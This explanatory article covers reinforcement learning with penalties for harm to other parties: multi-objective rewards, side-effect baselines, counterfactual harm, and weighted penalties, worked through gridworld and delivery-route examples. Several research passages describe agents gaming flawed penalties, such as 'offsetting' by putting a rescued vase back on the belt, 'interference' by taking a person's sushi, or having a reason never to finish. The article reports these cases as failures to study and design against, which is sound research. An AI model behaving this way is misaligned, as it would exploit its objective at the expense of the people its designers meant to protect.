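# Reinforcement learning with a penalty for harm to others

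## Reward, harm and the second objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to what happens. A delivery agent, for example, might gain points for each parcel that arrives and lose a few for each minute on the road. Training makes the agent good at earning reward, but it does nothing for anyone whose losses the reward leaves out, and a reward that covers a single task leaves out nearly everybody. Researchers have therefore tried giving agents a second objective of limiting the harm they do to other parties. A party counts as "other" if the agent affects it and its reward is not the agent's own. It may be a person, another program, or a group that is far away when the agent acts.

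### Agent, policy and return

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The model is called "Markov" because it makes the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An episode is one complete run of the task.

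Over an episode the rewards add up to the return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step adds 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, to the return, while with γ = 1 it adds the full 10. The environment and sometimes the policy involve chance, so the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describes the goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

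The agent does not start out knowing the transition and reward functions. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) notes that it has to explore to find out how to get reward. So a harm to third parties that changes neither the agent's rewards nor its later chances of reward has no effect on the policy, however long training goes on.

### What a task reward leaves out

Much of the later work starts from an example that Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. An objective about one part of the environment, they wrote, "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and then even a tiny gain on the task can justify a major disruption elsewhere.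 The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list in advance everything a robot might damage.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measured how little an agent can gain by harming another. In their gridworld (a simulated map of squares), two agents each have to make a box in a factory and then leave. Each step lowers an agent's score by 1, and there is only one key to the factory. One agent learns while the other follows a fixed script. When trained only on its own reward, the learning agent left with the key and scored −24. The other agent could not get into the factory and scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the learning agent's score by 1, to −25, and raised the other agent's by 90, to −33.

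When the researchers added a fraction of the other agent's reward to the learner's, any fraction above 1/90, or about 0.011, made returning the key the better policy. That threshold depends on values the researchers made up, so it doesn't apply outside their gridworld. The reason for the failure does apply elsewhere, because a learner that gives zero weight to another agent's reward will ignore any loss to that agent, however large.

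Economists call a cost of this kind an externality because it falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024) apply the idea to learning agents in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*. On their account, an externality arises when an agent takes an action that benefits itself and harms others without paying an appropriate cost, as with pollution, overfishing and traffic. The parallel is close because the firm in an economics textbook and the agent in an MDP both maximise a quantity that leaves out losses to others.

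Amodei and colleagues had already argued that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. On that view, breaking the vase matters only because somebody wanted it whole.

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated the economic version with a learning agent that travels along a line towards a goal. The agent can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute moderately, or take a detour that delays it but cleans up some of the accumulated pollution. Pollution lowers another party's reward, while the agent's own reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly. Trained on that reward alone, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action, pollution accumulated, and the sum of the two parties' rewards stayed low. With a flat subsidy for the detour, the agent took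 more detours early in the episode, pollution fell and the sum rose. (Helou set the subsidy to offset the agent's loss from the detour, which a regulator may not know.) The learning algorithm was the same in both cases, so the reward caused the pollution.

### Three routes

In a smaller case that is easier to calculate, a delivery agent picks one of three routes in each episode. This is its only decision, so discounting has no effect.

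| Route | Reward to the agent | Harm to residents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0 |

The figures in the last column are hard to estimate. Estimating them requires, among other things, a baseline, which is an outcome against which to measure the residents' losses, such as a day without deliveries. We assume for now that the figures are right. An agent trained on reward alone picks A, and it would still pick A if A did 600 units of harm and B's reward were 9.99.

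Accounting for the residents requires a second number, the harm signal, which is whatever training uses to record harm to other parties. The reward becomes a vector with two components, the agent's own reward and the negative of the harm signal, so higher is better for both. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls an MDP with this kind of reward a multi-objective Markov decision process. The states, actions and transitions stay the same, but the return and its expected value, written **V** in the paper, become vectors. Route A is worth (10, −6), route B (7, −3) and route C (5, 0).

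When each policy has a single number, any two policies have an order: one is better, or they tie. Vectors allow only a partial order. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every } i \text{ and } V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for some } i$$

None of the three routes dominates another. A earns 3 more than B but does 3 more units of harm, and B earns 2 more than C but also does 3 more units of harm. A therefore earns 5 more than C and does 6 more units of harm. By contrast, B dominates a route that earns 6 and does 4 units of harm, because B earns more and does less harm. Nobody who wanted more reward and less harm would choose that route over B. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so neither reward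 nor harm can be improved without making the other worse. If the agent must settle on one route, A, B and C are all on the front.

If an agent can choose between routes at random, its expected reward and expected harm can fall between those of the fixed routes. B is then no longer on the Pareto front, because some mixtures of A and C give more reward and less harm on average.

An average may not be the right measure. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a daily traveller might want time and cost to balance out over months of travel or on every single trip, and the two aims call for different methods. Their clearer example is medical treatment, because a patient gets only one outcome and is not helped by a good average. Residents could be in either position. A little noise every day may be about as bad over a year as a lot of noise every other day, but a quiet week does not make up for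 a serious injury to the person who suffers it.

Dominance also doesn't determine which of the undominated policies on the front to choose. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) point out in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that moral objectives typically have no common scale. Someone therefore still has to decide how much reward to give up to avoid a unit of harm.

### Why not a single number?

Some researchers hold that a single scalar reward can represent any set of aims, so the designer could include the harm in the reward instead of keeping it as a second number. Hayes and colleagues reply that this requires a function, fixed before training, that turns the vector of objectives into one number, and that the people who will live with the result often cannot specify that function. The objection to a second number is stronger when they can. Hayes and colleagues say a weighted sum would usually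 be the right function if every objective corresponded to goods with a market price, but harm to residents seldom has a price.

In practice, engineers tend to set the penalty by trial and error. They choose a value, train the agent and adjust the penalty until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this covers only the settings somebody happened to try, so an acceptable policy may be far from the best available one. They also object that it leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that other people, such as a government, should decide. One of their cases is the control of a wet clutch, which should engage both fast and smoothly, and where engineers can check the result. An early study used a single hand-built reward and got acceptable results. A later one compared policies that weighed speed and smoothness differently and found some that were better.

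Hand-built rewards may not transfer well either. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) cites 2023 work by Booth and colleagues, which found that designers can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings. When those change, the earlier performance ranking of reward functions is a poor guide to their new ranking.

Combining reward and harm into a single number also obscures what happened. If harm is subtracted from reward one for one, route A scores 4, the same as a route that earned 4 and hurt nobody. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot broke a vase. If the robot has one scalar value, the explanation might be that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it might be that swerving would have made damage to the vase very unlikely but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner can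 then question whether that estimate is right, or whether the bump would have done the dog much harm.

Even with separate numbers for reward and harm, the harm total doesn't show how losses are distributed. The 6 units of harm on route A might be six households that lose 1 unit each, or one household that loses 6. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to distinguish such cases by giving each stakeholder a separate objective, but they add that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives and that most work considers two to four. They also set a condition that is hard to meet, which is that the objectives must include every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant. A counted party is anyone whose losses enter the harm signal, and everyone else is an uncounted party. If route C ran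 past a warehouse whose night staff nobody had thought of, its recorded harm would still be 0.

### Ways to combine reward and harm

Amodei and colleagues mentioned both penalizing impact and giving the agent a limited "budget" for it. Researchers have since worked out these and several other ways to use the separate numbers for reward and harm.

- The simplest multiplies recorded harm by a penalty weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the reward.
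- A designer who does not want to fix λ in advance can compute the whole Pareto front and let somebody choose a point on it.
- A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) maximises return while keeping expected harm within a harm budget.
- A stricter budget applies in each episode, so that a quiet day cannot pay for a bad one.
- Strict priority puts harm first and uses reward only to choose among policies that do equally well on harm.
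- Where many agents learn side by side, an authority can tax each of them for the harm it does to the others.
- Each agent can instead train on its own reward plus a weighted share of other parties' rewards.

The last two matter most in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but they all lose if everyone does.

Two questions apply to each of these methods. The first is what the method guarantees, and under which assumptions. The second is whether a fall in recorded harm is a real reduction or displacement, meaning that the harm has moved to someone the harm signal does not count.

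Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give an example close to this case. Three agents want to reach an exit and lose 1 unit of reward per step. The shortest path crosses a garden owned by one of them, who loses 20 units whenever somebody walks through. With no weight on the owner's losses, the learning agent cuts across the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, a single later trespass counts as 200, so the learner gives up 50 units to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer route. The third agent's reward has the same weight as the learner's, so the objective includes its extra steps, but the owner's losses from a later trespass outweigh them. If that weight were zero, the learner would still build the fence, but the training signal would not reflect the third agent's longer walk.

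## What counts as harm to another party

The harm figures for the delivery agent's three routes all depend on the choice of baseline. If $V_i$ stands for how well party $i$ fares, the party's loss is

$$h_i = \max\big(0,\; V_i(\text{baseline}) - V_i(\text{outcome})\big)$$

The maximum stops a gain from counting as negative harm. The amount of harm depends on the baseline, even if nothing on the street changes. Suppose a rival firm sends its own van on any day when the agent stays at the depot, and that van leaves the residents 4 units worse off than a quiet street would. Compared with a quiet street, route A does 6 units of harm and route B does 3. Compared with a day when the agent stays at the depot, A does 2 and B does none.

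Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split a penalty of this kind into two choices: a baseline state $s'$, and a measure $d$ of how far the current state $s$ deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $\beta$ is a weight. They wanted to protect the environment in general, vases included, but a designer who cares only about people has to make the same two choices.

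### Starting state, inaction, or one step of inaction

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes the world. To test the other case, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With a starting-state baseline and a penalty on lost options, the agent took the dish. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the agent would have been penalized if the person had eaten it, and it avoided the penalty by preventing the meal. They call this interference. A delivery agent with the same baseline would have a reason to keep customers out of a bakery, because they would buy the bread that was there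 when the agent started.

The next baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for the whole episode. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has nothing to prevent, and in the experiments the interference disappeared. A second gridworld showed a different fault. A vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Under several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Similarly, a delivery agent would have a reason to take a sick resident's medicine away again after bringing it to her and collecting the reward.

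Part of the trouble is that the penalty also covers changes that are no loss to anyone. If it covered only the resident's losses, the agent would gain nothing by taking the medicine back, because she is better off than the baseline. But an agent that had made her 5 units better off could then do her 5 units of harm without penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noticed this problem in their own penalty, which uses the starting state as its baseline. Under that penalty, the best policy might still do damage, along with just enough good to make up for it.

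The third baseline, stepwise inaction, replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. The agent is then penalized for each action only once, when it acts, so it has no continuing penalty to escape. Every penalty that used this baseline passed both the sushi and the vase tests. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual fix is to simulate what happens after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on, and compare the two futures.

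That repair also fails in some cases. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the broken vase and penalizes the agent for it when the door opens. From then on, the vase also breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent doesn't reduce its penalty by closing the door behind it. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. In an example from the 2018 paper, a car is on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty.

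In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues favoured stepwise inaction. In 2020 they went back to inaction from the start of the episode, because it gives the agent a reason to close the door. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own effect, but saving the vase was the task, while opening the door was only a means to one. No baseline captures that distinction, so they leave it to the task reward, which could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact instead of once for removing it from the belt. That seems right to me only if the designer can describe the task properly, which is easier than listing everything the agent should not do.

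### What the agent can still do

The other choice is what to measure. Krakovna and colleagues began with unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get from the current state $s_t$ back to the baseline state $s'_t$. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there, decreases with the number of steps it needs, and is 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way, pushing it in either direction is irreversible, but one direction leaves the box stuck in a corner for good. With the unreachability penalty, the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner, whichever baseline the researchers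 used.

Their replacement, relative reachability, averages over all the states that have become harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

This solved the box problem, but it is still an odd measure of damage. Suppose there are ten vases, the agent's position is ignored, and each state counts as either reachable or unreachable. There are 1,024 combinations of whole and broken vases. Breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, while breaking the tenth adds about 0.001, though its owner would probably not consider the damage that much smaller.

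Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, swaps reachable states for a set $\mathcal{R}$ of other reward functions, and measures how much the agent's ability to earn each of them has changed:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

The reward functions can be random. Because the measure uses the absolute value, it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses, though a designer can choose to count only losses. This measure also passed the box test.

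The future-task method of 2020 starts from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. A broken vase rules out every later task that needs a vase. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for the tasks it could still complete:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $V_i^*(s)$ is the best the agent could do on it from state $s$, and $D(s)$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before that. On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere again, because a dish that somebody eats can't be used in later tasks. The agent took the sushi in every episode. Krakovna and colleagues then rewarded the agent only for what it could also have achieved after following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic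 environment, this replaces $V_i^*(s)$ with the smaller of $V_i^*(s)$ and $V_i^*(s')$, where $s'$ is the state the baseline policy would have reached. The agent stopped interfering, and they proved that in deterministic environments the extra reward never gives it a reason to interfere.

An exact version of the method avoided every side effect in the gridworlds where the researchers could run it. It ran out of memory in the hardest gridworld, where an agent collecting coins can wedge up to three boxes against the walls. A neural-network approximation wedged about one box per episode there, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

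All of these quantities describe the acting agent. The hungry person matters only because the agent can no longer reach the sushi. A delivery van that wakes a whole street at five in the morning loses none of its own abilities, so the harm could be zero under each of these measures.

### What other parties can expect

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues argue for explicit terms for others on these grounds: the same effect can be good for one agent and bad for another, and other agents may have different abilities from the one that is learning. In their main setting, the learning agent finishes its task first and the others then act in whatever state it has left behind, each following a fixed policy. The learner's reward is

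$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is its own task reward, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much its own reward and the others' prospects count. The learner need not know exactly who will come next. It has a set of possible value functions $V$, each giving the return that somebody could expect from a state, and a probability $P(V)$ for each. The simplest version of $F$ is the expected return of whoever follows:

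$$F(s') = \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

They compared this with the plain task reward and with a version, following Krakovna and colleagues, in which the learner considers only its own ability to do the later tasks. The setting was a shared kitchen with four scenarios. In the first, leaving the fridge open ruins the next agent's ingredients. In the second, the learner cooks with peanuts and the next agent is allergic. In the third, a tall learner can put the salt on a high shelf that a shorter agent takes longer to reach. In the fourth, the next agent needs a hot oven. Each cell gives the learner's extra steps, then the next agent's.

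| Learner considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task only | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, 0 |
| Its own later abilities | 1, 0 | 1, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

When the two agents are alike, a learner that considers its own future does just as well. This approach fails in the peanut scenario because the learner has no allergy, so it wipes the kitchen down but doesn't disinfect it. The researchers designed these small scenarios to bring out the difference, gave the learner the next agent's exact value function, and ran the rival method without the baseline policy that Krakovna and colleagues recommend. The scenarios are therefore weak evidence of how often the difference matters in practice, but they do show that a measure of the agent's own abilities cannot replace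 a measure of someone else's.

The oven scenario also shows that this version of $F$ is not purely a measure of harm, since it pays the learner for saving the next agent two steps. To penalise harm alone, the researchers cap each value at its level in the starting state $s_0$:

$$F(s') = \sum_V P(V) \min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$$

They also describe a variant that replaces returns with a check of whether others can still begin a given task, such as fetching a parcel from a locked mail room. That may be easier to determine than how much a party values the parcel.

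Explicit terms require someone to supply the value functions, and if these are wrong, the agent may do harm that its harm signal doesn't register. An agent that is penalized for others' losses only when it finishes may also have a reason never to finish. The researchers prove that this cannot happen under the first version of $F$ if there is no discounting, every step of the agent's own task has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. There is no such guarantee for other reward schemes.

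### Counterfactual harm

The capped reward depends on the world's initial and final states. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that these states are not enough to measure harm, because two actions can lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities and still differ in how much harm they do.

One example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the people treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

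To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare each outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action $\bar{a}$, here no treatment:

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\big\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a,x,y)\big\}$$

In the formula, the agent took action $a$ in context $x$, and outcome $y$ followed. The probability is how likely outcome $y^*$ would have been under the default, given everything that did happen, and $U$ is the affected person's utility. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in expected utility. If survival is worth 1, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both raise expected utility by 0.3, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer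 either.

Adding an extra penalty for a death after treatment 2 is simpler, but it gives the same result only while the treatments' effects stay the same. If treatment 1 became the one that kills and treatment 2 became harmless, the extra penalty would steer the agent towards treatment 1. The paper's main theorem generalises this. An action is strictly harmful if some other action is at least as good for the person in expectation and does less expected harm. The theorem applies when the person's utility depends on outcomes, not just on which action the agent takes, and the agent has a default action and at least two others. For any objective that depends only on context, action and outcome, there is then some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes a policy maximising the objective strictly harmful, even if the agent is retrained after the change.

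The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not how likely it is. An objective that subtracts counterfactual harm is never strictly harmful in this sense, but it needs a causal model of the world, because no experiment can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Krakovna and colleagues had already run into this difficulty. In their example, a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of days, and the agent should leave the visitor alone on those days and protect the vase on the others. This requires a comparison with what would have happened on that particular day, which they did not see how to make outside a simulator.

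Where a model is available, using it can greatly reduce harm. Richens and colleagues fitted one to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They found that a dose lower than the one that maximised the average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

### Defaults, causes and losses that would have happened anyway

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to both parts of this definition, the default action and the notion of cause.

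A doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient. But if the default is whatever a competent agent would do, the doctor did no harm, because the prescription matches the default. Beckers and colleagues propose a default utility instead, a level of wellbeing that the person can reasonably expect. A waiter who gets no tip falls below it in the United States but not in a country without tipping. Richens and colleagues reply that the doctor's case only calls for a different default, no treatment, because the question is what the drug did, not whether the doctor behaved properly. Both approaches require someone to choose the default, and both groups regard that freedom as a strength. It is also a weakness in a harm signal, because the firm that runs the delivery agent may choose the default.

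The second objection concerns losses that would have happened anyway. A man dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body that would have killed him had he been alive. He would have died even without the heart attack, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without it implies that it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets them hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. With that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. On their account, an action harms someone if the person ends up below the default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

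This is a practical problem for delivery agents. Suppose one agent's van wakes the residents of a street at five, but a rival's van would have woken them at five past if the first van had stayed away. The simple comparison gives the first agent a harm of 0. If the rival's agent uses the same definition, it also records 0 on the days when it goes first, so the residents are woken at five every morning and neither agent records any harm.

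Richens and colleagues can handle such cases too, by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. For the van, they would ignore the effect its absence would have had on the rival. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the paths freely can tailor the answer. Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample. An officer does not try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death, although nothing the officer could have done would have prevented it. I find neither side's rule safe to apply without looking at the case.

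The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and hurt him more. If those were the only two options, the manufacturer can say that the car chose the lesser harm. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both the fence and the stationary car. If the model includes that third option, the car harmed him without justification. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle who is right.

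Estimates of harm also depend on whose model is used. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI's internal model of the world, based on what that model predicts would have happened under a different decision, given that a baseline decision had a harmless outcome. Under this definition, an agent with a faulty model can expect no harm from an action that in fact does a great deal.

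### Failing to rescue

Suppose the delivery van drives past an injured cyclist. If the baseline is inaction, this does the cyclist no harm, since an idle agent would not have helped either. Richens and colleagues accept this result for a passer-by with no duty of care. In their terms, the passer-by fails to benefit the person, which may still be morally wrong. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment, the default is to treat, so doing nothing is harmful.

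Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a side-effect penalty in a gridworld where a person is trapped in a large water vat and the agent can smash the vat on its way to a goal. The penalty used the stepwise inaction baseline and measured losses in the agent's ability to earn random rewards. Because it discouraged smashing the vat, agents with this penalty rescued the person in at most 0.3% of episodes on the four maps with a trapped person. On one of these maps the vat stood on the shortest path, and an agent with no penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time by taking that path.

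Tong and colleagues then added a term that counts the trapped person's gains as well as losses. The agent uses its own value functions to estimate what the person's position would be worth if the agent were there, so it needs no information about the person's rewards. Rescue rates rose to at least 99.5% on all four maps. The estimate works here because the agent would also get stuck in a vat. It would probably work less well for the peanut allergy, which the learner does not share.

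A penalty for leaving others worse off than if the agent had done nothing will not make the agent rescue them, so a designer who wants rescues has to reward benefits to others or measure harm against a baseline in which the agent helps.

### Gains to one party and losses to another

Suppose a new route leaves one household 5 units better off and another 4 units worse off. If the designer adds the two changes together, the total is +1 and there is no penalty. If the designer counts only the losses, the harm is 4.

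The capped reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues can count this as harm or not, depending on whether each household has its own value function. If each does, the cap removes the gain of 5 and the loss of 4 remains. But their framework also allows one value function to represent several parties together. The gain then offsets the loss before the cap applies, and the reward includes no penalty for harm.

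In an example of this choice, six agents enter a room from different places, each wanting to play with a doll. The first to play decides where to leave it. When it maximises the others' expected return, it leaves the doll near the majority. When it maximises the return of whoever would do worst, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent has the least distance to travel. When it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving the doll anywhere else would make agent 6 worse off.

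Counting only losses protects agent 6, but it also blocks changes that nearly everyone would welcome. A route that gave one household 500 and made another lose 4 would carry the same penalty as the route that gave 5. Adding up the losses hides who bears them, and it can also give answers that seem plainly wrong. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) show this for the sum of each person's expected harm and discuss alternatives from decision theory.

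Adding up different parties' losses also means assuming a common scale. In the garden example, who gives way depends on how the owner's loss from a trespass compares with a walker's loss from extra steps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that weighting parties differently might correct for such differences, but acknowledge that the right weights may be hard to find. The figures 6, 3 and 0 for routes A, B and C are sums of household losses relative to a day without deliveries. They leave out gains, and a unit of loss counts the same in every house.

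## Subtracting a weighted penalty from the reward

The harm figures describe the three routes but don't tell the agent which one to take. The simplest way to get a decision is to put a price on harm. Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy π, and let $H(\pi)$ be its expected recorded harm, with the same discounting. The agent then maximises

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = R(\pi) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The penalty weight λ is the most reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of recorded harm. With λ = 2, it will give up at most 2 points to spare the residents 1 unit of harm.

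Much of the method's appeal is that it turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with one reward. Sums and averages are linear, so maximising $J_\lambda$ is the same as training on the reward $r - \lambda h$ at every step, where $h$ is the harm recorded at that step. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) point out in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* that the standard learning algorithms and their convergence proofs then apply unchanged. They usually do not apply unchanged to non-linear rules, such as a penalty on the square of the total harm.

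### What any positive weight guarantees

For any λ > 0, a policy π that maximises $J_\lambda$ is on the Pareto front. If some π′ dominated π, it would have at least as much return and at most as much harm, and would be strictly better on at least one of the two. Since λ is positive, $R(\pi') - \lambda H(\pi')$ would then be larger than $R(\pi) - \lambda H(\pi)$, so π would not be optimal. The argument fails when λ = 0, because an agent with two equally rewarding routes might take the more harmful one.

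Harm also cannot rise as λ rises. Let π₁ be optimal for λ₁ and π₂ for a larger weight λ₂, with returns $R_1, R_2$ and harms $H_1, H_2$. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 H_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 H_2 \qquad\qquad R_2 - \lambda_2 H_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 H_1$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(H_1 - H_2) \ge 0$$

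so $H_1 \ge H_2$. The first inequality then gives $R_1 \ge R_2$, which means that a higher weight never brings more reward either.

Neither proof assumes anything about the environment, but both apply only to recorded harm and to the policy that maximises $J_\lambda$, which training may not find. For example, if route C runs past the warehouse whose night staff nobody counted, a higher λ can send more vans past them.

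### The route that no weight selects

For the delivery agent, route A scores 10 − 6λ, route B scores 7 − 3λ and route C scores 5.

| λ | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 5 |

Route A scores highest when λ is below 5/6, and route C scores highest when λ is above 5/6. Route B scores higher than A only when λ is above 1, and higher than C only when λ is below 2/3, so it never scores highest, even though neither A nor C dominates it.

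A graph with harm on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis shows why no λ selects B. The straight line from C, at (0, 5), to A, at (6, 10), is at 7.5 when harm is 3, so B, at (3, 7), is half a point below it. All outcomes with the same score lie on a line of slope λ, and maximising the score means moving that line up as far as it can go while still touching an achievable outcome. The outcome it touches there is always on the outer, convex edge of the achievable set, and B is below that edge. If B earned 8 instead of 7, it would be above the line from C to A, and any λ between 2/3 and 1 would select it. In general, as Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar note, a weighted sum can select only part of the Pareto front.

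If only the residents' average harm matters, missing B is no loss, because a daily coin toss between A and C does better, with an average reward of 7.5 and an average harm of 3. But a fixed weight gives the agent no reason to toss the coin. At λ = 5/6, A, C and every mixture of them score exactly 5. At any other weight, either A or C is strictly better than the rest, so raising λ from 0.83 to 0.84 cuts harm from 6 straight to 0. Algorithms that adjust λ during training to meet a target for average harm can reach the mixtures. If the residents need a limit on each day's harm, however, missing B can be a loss, because B never does more than 3 units of harm, while any mixture that includes A does 6 on some days.

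### A weight that rules out every violation

A designer who wants the least harmful outcome can still reach it despite the dent, because that outcome is at the end of the front, and the end is always on the outer edge. Route C, the least harmful route, scores highest at every λ above 5/6. The strongest guarantee for a fixed weight relies on the end of the front being on the outer edge. The approach goes back to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto et al.), which proposed building environments in which an agent provably learns to behave ethically while pursuing its own objective.

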